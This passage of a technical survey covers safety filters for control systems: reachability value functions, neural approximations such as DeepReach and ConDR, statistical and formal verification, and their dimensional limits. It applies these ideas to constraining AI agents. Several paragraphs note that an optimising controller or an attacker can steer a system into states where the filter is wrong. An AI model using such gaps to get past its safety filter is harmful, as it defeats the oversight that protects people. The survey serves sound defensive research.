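The check covers only a finite series of moments up to the time limit, not the intervals between them. It includes no control or disturbance, and it uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic without guaranteed bounds on the rounding errors. Other methods handle inputs and the gaps between time steps, but the billion-variable result covers neither. Comparing it with the six-variable limit of grid methods is therefore misleading, because those methods solve a much harder problem.

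### Simulating the way out

A filter can also work without V. Before passing an action, it simulates the system taking that action and then switching to the fallback. If the simulated system avoids the failure set and ends in a state where it is known to stay safe, such as parked, the filter passes the action. Otherwise it applies the fallback, which the previous check showed to work. Hsu and colleagues' induction proof covers such a filter if every simulation is correct.

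Simulating one trajectory takes longer for a system with more variables, but the computing time doesn't multiply with each added variable as it does on a grid. Backup filters always simulate the same fallback, while predictive filters search for a new sequence of actions at each step and keep the last one that worked in case the search fails. If the search misses a safe sequence, the filter restricts the system more than necessary but still keeps it safe.

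The filter allows only states from which its fallback succeeds. Suppose the car's fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s², half of what the brakes can do. From 20 m/s the car then needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40. The filter therefore intervenes much earlier than necessary, but the car still never hits the wall.

Disturbances make the check harder, since one simulation shows only one possible outcome. The worst disturbance for the car is obviously a constant push towards the wall, but the worst one for a walking robot isn't obvious. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained two neural networks against each other in simulation, one as the fallback and the other as an adversary trained to make the robot fail. For each proposed action, their filter simulates the fallback running against the adversary. They used a 36-variable model of a four-legged robot and tested the filter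 on two real robots, tugging at them and walking them over terrain that was not in the model.

A successful match proves only that this fallback survives this adversary from this state in this simulator. A stronger adversary might have won. A certificate would require a proof that the adversary is the worst possible or that the fallback withstands every disturbance within the bound. The robot tests are good evidence that the filter works, but they don't prove either claim.

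The simulator must also start from the robot's true state, and its prediction error must have a known bound. If the simulated car's position may be off by up to 3 metres, the filter must require 3 metres of extra distance. The simulation must also continue until the system reaches a state from which it is known to stay safe. If it stops too early, a car that is bound to crash later would pass the filter's check.

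### Some safe set is enough

Many of these methods find a safe set smaller than the largest one, which is enough for a certificate. Mitchell and Tomlin point out that one can overestimate the set of states that can lead to failure, then prove that the system never enters that larger set. The filter needs only a controlled invariant set that excludes failure and leaves room for useful work. Similarly, programmers prove software correct with an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A proof that computing V exactly takes exponential time would therefore not rule out a useful certificate that takes little computation for the same system.

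How much the filter must restrict actions depends on the structure of the system, which for an AI agent means the structure of its environment.

| Method | Structure it needs | Question about an agent's environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent parts | No shared variables, controls or disturbances | Do two workspaces share any files, passwords or users? |
| Overlapping parts | Each part predictable from its own variables, and no competition for a control | Can an action that protects one thing endanger another? |
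| Missing variables as disturbance | A true and narrow range for whatever the model omits | What is the worst that the omitted programs and people could do? |
| Hopf formula | Convex starting function, and dynamics that are linear or do not depend on the state | Is there a meaningful distance to failure? |
| Set-based methods for linear systems | Linear dynamics, and few directions that matter | Do effects grow in proportion to their causes? |
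| Trajectory check | A fallback that works and a simulator with bounded error | Can the filter try an action on a copy first? |

The Hopf formula and the linear methods look unpromising for agents, since a tiny change to a command can completely change its effect. Splitting is more promising, because engineers can create the structure it needs. An administrator can give two agents separate machines with no network connection between them, whereas no one can make a car's position independent of its heading. The conflict between the car's two parts can also arise with agents. If a hospital server is leaking patient records, shutting it down stops the leak but also cuts off the doctors who need the records. Separate checks for leaks and outages could each find a safe action even when no single action avoids both.

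A trajectory check doesn't require the dynamics to have a particular form, but it relies entirely on the simulator. A filter can run a database command on a copy of the database and inspect the result before touching the original. It can't test an e-mail this way, because there is no copy of the person who will read it.

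## Neural networks in place of the grid, with statistical guarantees

A neural network can approximate V without a grid, and researchers have trained such networks for systems with up to 80 state variables. However, the networks make errors, and nobody knows in advance at which states. Engineers therefore usually test the network at randomly drawn states, which gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof.

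### DeepReach

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) stores V in a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns the estimated value. The network has three layers of 512 units and over half a million adjustable weights. Each additional state variable adds one input and 512 weights, whereas on a grid it would multiply the memory needed.

Training a network normally requires examples of correct answers, which nobody can compute for a large system. Bansal and Tomlin instead trained their network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. At each training step they drew 65,000 states at random, computed the network's value and slopes at each one, and inserted these into the equation. The smaller of the two terms in the braces is zero everywhere for the exact V. The network's result differs from zero by an amount called the residual, and training adjusts the weights to make the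 residuals smaller on average.

For the car and the wall, suppose the network has learned V = x − v²/12, which would be right if the brakes delivered 6 m/s² instead of 5. At 20 m/s, full braking changes this estimate at a rate of −20 + (20/6) × 5, or about −3.3 metres per second. The exact V would stay constant, so the residual of −3.3 shows that the estimate is wrong, and it can be computed without knowing the exact V.

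A small residual does not guarantee that the network has learned the right V, because a function that equals −100 everywhere has zero slope and also satisfies the equation. Bansal and Tomlin therefore also required V to equal h at the end of the horizon, where the answer is known. They trained the network on that final moment first, then gradually added earlier times, so that each stretch built on one the network had already learned. They also used sine activation functions, because the more common choices reproduce slopes poorly, and both the residual and the fallback action depend on the slopes.

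Training took 16 hours for a problem in which one aircraft chases another, with three variables for their relative position and heading. The resulting tube differed from a grid solution by 0.43% in volume. Problems with six, nine and ten variables took 17, 20 and 25 hours.

The six-variable problem was the same chase, described by the position and heading of each aircraft. Its value function is no more complicated than before, and the network learned it about equally well. Paudel and Borquez also say that the computation needed to learn V depends mainly on how complex V is rather than on the number of variables. A V with many sharp folds in a few dimensions can take more computation to learn than a smooth V in many. Bansal and Tomlin did not expect their method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suggested that the value functions of many common robots have a hidden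 low-dimensional structure.

The nine-variable problem had one pursuer and two evaders. Analysing the vehicles in pairs misses states in which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other, since an evader's best escape from the pursuer may lead into the other evader. The network, trained on all three vehicles at once, found such states.

### Learning from simulated escapes

A network can have small residuals and still be badly wrong. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) trained DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The problem has just three variables, one of them a constant that sets the motor's strength. The network converged to a far too optimistic V, with a mean squared error of 7.81.

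As a remedy, they added approximate answers from simulation. They simulated 100 random sequences of control actions from a randomly drawn state, kept the one with the best worst-case margin, and repeated the process with variations of that sequence, for ten rounds in total. The margin of the best run is a cautious estimate of V, because the simulated drone achieved it and a better sequence may exist. With runs from 300 starting states, which took about a second to generate, the error fell to 0.009. For longer horizons, they simulated only part of the way and used the network's value for the rest, so those estimates are not guaranteed to be cautious. In a final phase, they penalised the network more heavily for classifying an unsafe state as safe.

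The table gives the share of states verified as safe by a sampling test that allows at most one bad state in a thousand. This is a share of the correct set for the 40-variable system and of the whole state space for the others.

| System | Variables | DeepReach | With simulated runs | Training time with simulated runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 3 | 0% | 24.6% (true safe set: 26.2%) | 0.1 hours |
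| Race car on a track | 7 | 0% | 76.1% | 5 hours |
| Quadcopter near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% | 3 hours |
| One variable driving 39 others | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% | 2.8 hours |

The race car took the longest, although it has far fewer variables than the last two systems. Its track has many bends, and its motion changes abruptly with speed. The 40-variable system is easier than it looks, because the 39 driven variables do not affect each other, so the problem splits into small parts. Without the backward extension in time, the verified share fell to zero for both the race car and the quadcopter.

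These simulations had no disturbance. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) added an opponent that chooses its moves from the slopes of the network's current V, so the opponent is only as strong as the network at that stage of training.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, handled systems with up to 80 variables. Their method simulates each control at both of its extremes and compares the network's values for the resulting states, so it doesn't need slopes. They also trained a filter for a race car that receives a 128 × 128 image of the track, which is over 16,000 numbers, although the car has only a few state variables. In simulation, the car had no collisions in 50 runs with the filter and crashed in about half without it.

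### Why a small average error is not enough

In the 80-variable problem, a state counts as safe if the system can reach its target from there. The network's mean squared error was only 0.023, yet it classified 2.1% of the unsafe states as safe.

A network that is accurate on average can still cause a crash. Suppose the car's network computes V exactly at 99% of states but gives a value 5 metres too high at the other 1%, so that the average error is 5 centimetres. At 36 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, the true value is −4. If this state is among the 1%, the network returns +1, the filter lets the car carry on, and the car hits the wall. If the value were 5 metres too low instead, the filter would only brake too early.

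The filter makes such errors more likely to matter. Because it intervenes as late as possible, the system can drift up to the boundary where V = 0, and there even a tiny error can change the sign of the computed V. DeepReach spreads its training states evenly over the whole space, so few lie near this boundary. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) identifies accuracy at the boundary as a weakness of DeepReach in complex systems.

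### Pushing the errors to the safe side

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changed the training so that errors tend to be cautious. DeepReach's loss ignores the sign of the residual. The estimate that assumed braking of 6 m/s² had a residual of −3.3 at 20 m/s. An estimate that assumes 4 m/s² has a residual of +5, so its loss is higher, even though a filter that used it would never let the car hit the wall.

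If the residual is never negative, the controller can always keep the estimated margin from falling. If the estimate also never exceeds h, the controller can keep the true margin positive until the horizon whenever the current estimate is positive. A function with both properties never exceeds the true V, so a filter that uses it is sound.

ConDR guarantees the second property by construction, because the network can only subtract from h. It trains for the first with a one-sided loss that is zero when the residual is at least ε and grows as the residual falls below that. The small margin ε leaves room for training errors. This loss alone led the network to classify every state as unsafe, so Givens and colleagues added a term that penalises classifying states as unsafe unnecessarily.

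They proved that the exact solution V_ε of the modified equation satisfies

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

where τ is the time left until the horizon. The upper bound means that V_ε never calls an unsafe state safe. The lower bound holds because subtracting ετ from V raises the residual by ε, so V − ετ meets the modified requirement, and V_ε is the largest function that does. In most of the experiments ε was 0.02 and the horizon one second, so V_ε is at most 0.02 below V, in a problem where vehicles collide at a distance of 0.25.

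The trained network only approximates V_ε. Givens and colleagues tested it on four systems, measuring how often it violated the inequalities at sampled states and how often the filtered system collided:

| System | Variables | Violations, DeepReach | Violations, ConDR | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, DeepReach | Collisions, ConDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 25% | 1% | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
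| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 52% | 3% | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 49% | 3% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadcopter | 13 | 49% | 3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

MADR violated the inequalities at 48–50% of sampled states. On the quadcopter, DeepReach's filter prevented almost no collisions. ConDR's filter prevented more while intervening in only 1.4% of time steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach. The collision rates come from starting states that nobody had verified as safe, so some crashes may have been unavoidable.

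The margin also partly protects against a wrong model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed, the collision rate stayed roughly level until the relative change in speed reached about ε, and then rose.

Givens and colleagues also proved that a network with some violations can still give a sound filter. If the residual is nowhere more than δ below zero, raising the filter's threshold from 0 to δ times the horizon is enough. To estimate δ, they drew 200,000 random pairs of a state and a time, ranked the violations from smallest to largest, and took number 198,137, which is slightly past the 99th percentile to allow for chance. This gave 99.9% confidence that the violation is at most δ on 99% of the states and times, as weighted by the sampling. But the proof requires the bound to hold everywhere, and the remaining 1% could contain much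 larger violations. They therefore say that the adjusted tube is not a formal certificate.

### What the two percentages mean

The same kind of statement can describe crashes directly. Suppose an engineer draws 688 states independently from those that a network calls safe, simulates the fallback from each one, and sees no failure. If 1% or more of the states the network calls safe led to failure, the chance of seeing no failure in 688 draws would be at most 0.99^688, which is just under 0.1%. The engineer can therefore claim with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of the states the network calls safe are safe.

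The 99% is a share of states, weighted by how likely the sampling is to draw them. The 99.9% is the confidence in that claim. If many engineers followed this procedure with their own random samples, at most about one in a thousand would make a false claim. The calculation doesn't use the number of state variables, so the method works for large systems, but it doesn't show where the bad states are.

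Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, applied this idea to DeepReach. They simulated the network's fallback from a batch of states it classified as safe. If any run failed, they raised the filter's threshold to the highest value among the failed starts and tested a new batch, repeating this until every run in a batch passed. To claim 99.9% safety with a confidence of 1 − 10^-16, they needed 75,683 states per batch. For three cars with nine variables in total, the higher threshold removed 26% of the states the network had classified as safe.

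A single bad region can raise the threshold for the whole state space. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allowed some runs to fail and weakened the guarantee accordingly. In one test with the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, and they concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set was safe. In another comparison, lowering the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the verified set from 56% of the state space to 81%.

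Lin and Bansal derived this result in two ways. Scenario optimisation treats every sampled state as a constraint on the solution and lets the engineer discard a few of these constraints. Conformal prediction ranks the errors on a set of test cases and uses the ranking to bound the error on the next case. They proved that the common form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation, so the two methods give the same guarantee for this purpose.

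Both versions rely on the simulator, but neither relies on the network being accurate, because a simulated run that avoids failure shows that its starting state was safe. However, the runs include no disturbance, and Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work. Each run also follows the fallback from start to finish, whereas in use the controller chooses most of the actions and the filter has to evaluate a new state at every step.

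### Sampled states and visited states

Suppose 1% of the states that a filter passes are lost, and the system has a 1% chance of meeting one at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A robot that updates its controls 30 times a second takes 100 steps in a little over three seconds.

Successive states of a real system are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. If the bad states lie close together, most runs may miss them all. An engineer who doesn't know where the bad states lie can only add up the chances of failure at each step, which reach 100% after 100 steps. Keeping the total to 1% would require 99.99% safety at each step instead of 99%.

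Even this calculation assumes the system visits states as often as the sampling drew them. In their 2026 experiments, Feng and colleagues had two cars pass each other beside a stranded vehicle. They could verify only 3.8% of all possible states as safe, largely because most random states have a car facing the wrong way or speeding towards an obstacle. When they sampled only states with the cars at opposite ends of the road, driving slowly towards their goals, they could statistically verify all of them as safe.

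A controller that optimises can make the mismatch much worse. For example, a race car's filter might be wrong at only 0.01% of states, all of which involve cutting one corner at high speed. A controller that searches for the fastest lap may well find this line, because the filter blocks other dangerous shortcuts but not this one. The car would then enter those states on every lap. An attacker who can influence the car would also look for states where the filter is wrong.

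In Givens and colleagues' six-variable chase, the network labelled only 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe. But when the evader started from states known to be safe, it collided in 2.1% of runs against a pursuer that simply steered towards it, and in 7.8% against one that used a learned worst-case strategy. Mislabelled states may not explain all of these collisions, because the filter also uses the slopes of V to steer, and these can be wrong even where V has the correct sign.

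Making a filter more cautious can also take the system into unfamiliar states. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) tested five separately trained networks as safety filters for a simulated car overtaking on a highway, a system with ten state variables. They measured how much each network overestimated safety and raised its threshold to compensate. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Four of the filters reduced this to between 2% and 8%, but the fifth, which had the largest correction, still failed in 22%. They think this filter intervened so early that its fallback had to act in situations that were rare in its training.

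They solve this by testing the whole system. They draw starting states from the distribution expected in use, run the controller and the filter together, and count the runs that fail. That count bounds the chance that the next run fails, so they don't need to combine the chances of failure at each step. However, the guarantee applies only to the controller they tested, whereas a sound filter protects any controller. A guarantee from whole runs, or from an agent's logs, stops holding when the agent or its tasks change enough to alter what it does.

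*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) extends a guarantee to a new controller by widening the safety margin in proportion to the change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also adds an allowance for the difference between the old and new controllers. The 2025 method requires a known limit on how strongly other agents react when the controller changes. Such a limit is plausible for a small adjustment to a robot's path, but much harder to establish when an operator replaces one language model with another.

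A filter can also adjust its threshold as it observes its own errors. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) proves that the long-run share of steps with an error then stays below a chosen level. This result applies to the states the system visits, so it avoids the mismatch with a separate sample. But it limits only the average, and a single error could destroy the robot. Ruling out such an error wherever a controller or an attacker steers the system requires a proof that covers every state.

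## Proofs about trained networks over every state

Givens and colleagues did not obtain such a proof because sampling could not bound the residual at every state and time. Software that analyzes whole regions at once can bound it everywhere, but so far this has worked only for small networks and systems with at most six state variables.

### From the residual to the value

In the example of the car and the wall, the estimate x − v²/12 assumes brakes of 6 m/s², but the real ones deliver 5. Its residual under full braking is −v/6, which is never below −3.3 at speeds up to 20 m/s. Givens and colleagues correct the threshold by the worst violation times the horizon, which comes to 13.3 metres over four seconds. At 20 m/s the estimate is only 6.7 metres too high. The correction is twice this error because it assumes the worst residual for all four seconds, while the real residual shrinks as the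 car slows.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a two-sided version. If the network's value at the end of the horizon T is within ε₁ of h, and its residual is within ε₂ of zero at every state and time, then

|V_network − V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

A residual of at most ε₂ has the same effect as changing the margin by up to ε₂ per second, so its total effect is at most ε₂ times the remaining time. States where the network's value is above this bound are certainly safe, and states where it is below minus this bound are certainly lost. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) proves a similar result with separate corrections for errors in each direction. That result holds for candidate functions produced by any method.

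Some networks have kinks, where the slope jumps, and a proof over every state has to cover these too. The residual can be zero on both sides of a kink while the value is wrong. According to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), errors of this kind are optimistic. Solanki and colleagues use sine activations, which have no kinks.

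dReal, a solver for logical formulas over real numbers, checks the two conditions. It takes a formula describing the network and its slopes and searches for a state and time at which either condition fails. If it reports that none exists, this proves that both conditions hold. If it returns a violation, it may be spurious, because dReal allows small numerical errors when reporting violations. Training then resumes with a tenth of the samples drawn near the reported point, and dReal checks the new network.

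Solanki and colleagues report this loop for one system, an object on a line with a position, a velocity and a controllable acceleration. They computed the states it can reach within one second from a small disc of starting states, which is the same kind of problem solved forwards in time. The network had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons.

| Round | Error bound tried | Further training | Solver time | Result |
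| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 2 | 0.27 | None | 22 s | Violation found |
| 3 | 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 4 | 0.243 | None | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 5 | 0.2187 | None | 237 s | Violation found |

Further training could not reach 0.2187, so the final bound is 0.243. This bound is loose, since the function that defines the starting disc is only −0.5 at its centre. The solver needed almost three hours for a problem with two variables, which a grid would handle easily. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network in practice.

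### Straight lines around a curved network

A filter can use a control barrier function B instead of V. B is negative on the failure set, and wherever B is zero or more, some control keeps B's rate of change at or above −αB for a fixed positive α. With such controls, B can shrink towards zero but never cross it, so the states with B ≥ 0 form a controlled invariant set. Because this condition is an inequality, many functions satisfy it, and training a network only has to find one.

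*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks the inequality without dReal by enclosing every curved part of it between straight lines. For speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, for example, v² lies between 30v − 225 and 30v − 200. The car's value x − v²/10 therefore lies between x − 3v + 20 and x − 3v + 22.5, a gap of 2.5 metres. Halving the range, to speeds between 10 and 15 m/s, cuts the gap to a quarter, 0.625 metres.

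Their procedure first covers the state space with simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex it then

1. encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions and passes these through the layers to get linear bounds on B,
2. does the same for the slopes of B, which are products of the slopes of the layers,
3. bounds the dynamics by a linear approximation plus a guaranteed remainder,
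4. combines everything into one linear lower bound on the left-hand side of the inequality.

Products need an extra step because the product of two linear functions is curved. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, so pq is at least p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀, which is linear. A linear function on a simplex takes its lowest value at a corner, so the algorithm only has to check the corners. If the lower bound is nowhere negative, the inequality holds throughout the simplex. If the corresponding upper bound shows a violation, B is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge and repeats the check.

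On two benchmarks whose networks have two layers of 64 neurons, this method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The method also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, but dReal timed out on that network. Vertovec and colleagues ran these tests on an old desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. Their benchmarks have two or three state variables, except for a cart balancing a pole, which has four.

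The cart-pole appears to be the slowest case by far, at 2,147 seconds. Its network also had two layers of 64 neurons, but the check needed 3,026,098 regions, compared with 1,432 on the easiest benchmark and only 9,142 for the largest network.

### What grows with the network and what with the state

In linear bound propagation, a larger network mainly makes each region slower to check, because the bounds pass through more and bigger layers. It can also loosen the bounds, so that regions must be split further. The number of regions depends much more heavily on the state's dimension, and it grows exponentially with that dimension, just as the number of cells does when a grid is split.

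Linear bounds slow the exponential growth in the number of cells as variables are added. The error in the cell bounds that Tabbara and colleagues compute on a grid shrinks in proportion to the cell's width, so making the bounds a hundred times tighter takes a hundred times as many cells per variable. With linear bounds, it takes only ten times as many. In four dimensions, the total number of cells then grows by a factor of 10,000 instead of 100 million.

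A proof about a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) does not have to approximate the network. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so the network's output, B, forms a surface made of flat pieces. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that the set where B ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when, on each piece that the boundary B = 0 crosses, the motion never points out of the set. The paper's algorithm finds one such piece by bisecting a line between a safe and an unsafe state, then moves through neighbouring pieces until it has followed the entire boundary. The systems in the paper have no control input or disturbance.

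| System | State variables | Neurons in one hidden layer | Time to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 3.9 s |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 | 95 s |
| Complex | 3 | 32 | 5.3 s |
| Complex | 3 | 96 | 470 s |
| Linear4d | 4 | 32 | 88 s |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | 9,993 s |
| Decay | 6 | 20 | 19,842 s |

Adding neurons increases proof time more sharply in higher dimensions. Tripling the number of neurons made the proof take 24 times as long in two dimensions and 89 times as long in three. In four dimensions, an increase of only 50% made it take 113 times as long. Much of this growth comes from how the neurons divide the state space. Each neuron in a single hidden layer cuts the space along a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions. Thirty-two cuts divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, a four-dimensional space into 41,449 and a six-dimensional space into about 1.15 million.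 The boundary crosses only some of these pieces, but the number it crosses also rises steeply.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can choose which network to verify, so they can train one with few pieces. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shift each training state slightly and penalise the network if any neuron switches on or off as a result. They verify the network by mixed-integer linear programming, which uses a variable to record whether each neuron is on or off and searches through the combinations, ruling out whole groups at a time. N neurons can have up to 2^N combinations, but a network trained this way has far fewer.

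Yang and colleagues obtained verified networks for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The final check took 5.5 seconds for a six-variable robot arm and 172 seconds for a four-variable cart-pole. The arm's check was faster because its dynamics are linear. For nonlinear dynamics, they replace the equations of motion with another ReLU network, which adds pieces to the check. Verification also made the safe set smaller, and the arm's verified set contained only 40% of the states from which its controller stays safe.

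Most of the work is in training the network until it passes verification. A fast search looks for violations, training removes them, and the slow verifier runs once the search finds no more. But the search covers only states near its starting points, so it often misses violations elsewhere, and the verifier then runs without producing a proof. For the robot arm, Yang and colleagues needed 15 calls to the verifier.

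Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, look for regions of violations instead. They sample states from the whole space, label each one by whether the network violates the conditions there, and train an ensemble of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the space into boxes, and the algorithm keeps the boxes where the trees agree in predicting violations. It then draws new training states from these boxes and checks each one exactly before using it. The boxes only have to cover most of the violations, because the proof still comes from the verifier.

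They compared this with the older search, allowing 150 minutes per attempt. The table gives averages over three training runs. The certified share is again a fraction of the states from which the backup controller stays safe.

| Task | State variables | Certified, older search | Certified, enumeration | Total time, older search | Total time, enumeration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
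| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | None in time | 61.6% | Over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The ratios are rough because the older search's times varied greatly between runs, but the gain on the robot arm is still substantial. Drawing states at random from the whole space did not produce a verified network for the arm within 5,000 rounds. Enumeration did not enlarge the certified set for the cart-pole, where the curved boundary is hard to fit with boxes.

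Clement and colleagues also used the racing car's certificate as a filter. In five simulated runs among obstacles, the unfiltered controller crashed every time, the backup controller crashed four times, and the filtered car never crashed. The filtered car also avoided six obstacles on a real track. These results are encouraging, but they do not follow from the proof. The verified model keeps the free space on either side of the car constant, whereas that space changes as a car approaches an obstacle. The filter also brakes when the predicted state leaves the certified set. In addition, the safety theorem assumes that the network modelling the car's dynamics under the backup controller is exact throughout that set. Clement and colleagues suggest that an extra margin could account for the network's error, but they did not include one.

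### Patching a learned value on a grid

Another way to repair a network is to copy its values onto a grid and correct them there. In *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023) apply the ordinary grid update only at nodes near the boundary of the learned safe set. If a node's value falls, the algorithm updates that node and its neighbours again, and stops when no value near the boundary changes. They prove that if the algorithm converges, it finds the largest controlled invariant set inside the learned safe set, as far as the grid can represent it.

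Patching the learned function for a six-variable drone took about 16 million updates, compared with 1.6 billion on the full grid. Tonkens and colleagues estimate that this saving lets grid methods handle one or two more variables. With a controller that was not trained for the task, 57% of simulated flights were unsafe when the filter used the learned function, and 0.7% were unsafe when it used the patched one. With the full grid solution, 16% were unsafe, probably because the grid was too coarse.

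The guarantee covers only the grid nodes, so a state between them may still be unsafe. Tonkens and colleagues propose covering these gaps by adding a disturbance proportional to the grid spacing. That would make the filter more conservative, especially on the coarse grids that six variables require.

### What the hardness result implies

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits makes a ReLU network's output violate a given condition. Checking a proposed input is quick, but every known algorithm for finding one or ruling it out takes exponential time on some networks, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can avoid this. Measuring how much of the input space violates the condition is harder still, which is why Clement and colleagues only estimate the violating regions.

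The proof builds networks that encode logical puzzles, with one input for each yes-or-no variable in the puzzle. A hard puzzle needs many variables, so a hard network of this type needs many inputs. A value function for a robot arm has six inputs, so the theorem does not show that networks of that size are hard to verify, and the long running times above do not follow from it. The theorem applies more directly to AI agents, because a network that takes forty yes-or-no facts about an agent's situation as inputs could encode a puzzle with forty variables.

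The theorem also concerns the worst network of a given size, whereas an engineer needs only one good network that a verifier can handle. Yang and colleagues show that training can produce such networks for small systems, but other systems may not have one. A network with few pieces may be unable to describe a complicated safe set, and the largest safe set it can describe may be too small to be useful. The difficulty of the underlying reachability problem, whatever form the certificate takes, is a separate question.

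### The highest dimensions so far

Researchers have trained value networks for systems with 80 state variables, but as of late 2026 no method covered here has produced a sound certificate for more than six. The six-variable certificates are for simpler problems than the full two-player game, with no disturbance and either no control or a fixed controller.

| Method | Most state variables certified soundly | Main restrictions |
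| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds on grid cells (Tabbara and colleagues) | Four, plus a small part of the state space of a five-variable car | Checks safety only at discrete moments |
| Residual check with dReal (Solanki and colleagues) | Two | Network of 16 neurons |
| Linear bound propagation (Vertovec and colleagues) | Four | No disturbance |
| Piece-by-piece check (Ren and colleagues) | Six | No control or disturbance, about 20 neurons |
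| Mixed-integer check (Yang and colleagues, Clement and colleagues) | Six | Fixed backup controller, with networks in place of nonlinear dynamics and failure sets |
| Local patching (Tonkens and colleagues) | None, though tested with up to six | Guarantee only at grid nodes |

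## Proved limits on computing reachability, and how software is verified despite them

The six-variable record reflects the methods people have tried so far, and a better method could break it. Theorems about every possible method would be a more serious obstacle. Several exist, but their exact statements are narrower than these loose summaries: computing a value function takes exponential time, planning with hidden information is undecidable, and no program can predict what other programs will do. The last theorem is about software, yet engineers have proved safety properties of flight-control software and operating systems.

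### Systems known only by sampling

*The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) showed that the curse of dimensionality is not limited to grids. The paper considers systems that move at random at each step, with n state variables and m control variables, all between 0 and 1. An algorithm has to compute the lowest expected total cost from each state, with later costs reduced by a discount factor α. It can learn about the system only by submitting a current state, a control and a next state, and receiving the cost of the step and the probability density of that move. Both are Lipschitz continuous, so neither can jump between nearby points.

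To get every value right to within ε, any algorithm needs on the order of

(1 / ((1 − α)²ε))^(2n+m)

questions for the hardest systems in this class. The exponent is the number of coordinates in a question. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the number of questions by 32 for a system with two state variables and one control, and by 8,192 for one with six state variables and one control. Known grid methods need no more questions than this, up to a constant factor.

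The proof uses a hypothetical opponent who answers the algorithm's queries. It divides the space of possible queries into small cubes. If the algorithm makes too few queries, many cubes contain none. Inside those cubes, the opponent can make moves to low-value states slightly more likely, and moves to high-value states slightly less likely, without contradicting any earlier answer. The algorithm returns the same result for the original system and the altered one. Their true values differ by more than 2ε, so the result is wrong by more than ε for at least one of them.

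A similar argument works for reachability. Suppose a system with n variables between 0 and 1 never moves, so that V equals h, and h has a Lipschitz constant of 1. An algorithm measures h at many states and gets 0.05 every time. Divide the space into cubes with sides of 0.1. If one cube contains no measurement, h could fall to zero at its centre, making that a failure state. To rule this out, the algorithm has to measure in every cube, which takes a million measurements for six variables and 10^20 for twenty. In the car park example, the post was between the nodes of one particular grid, but any set of measurements that is too sparse can miss a failure state.

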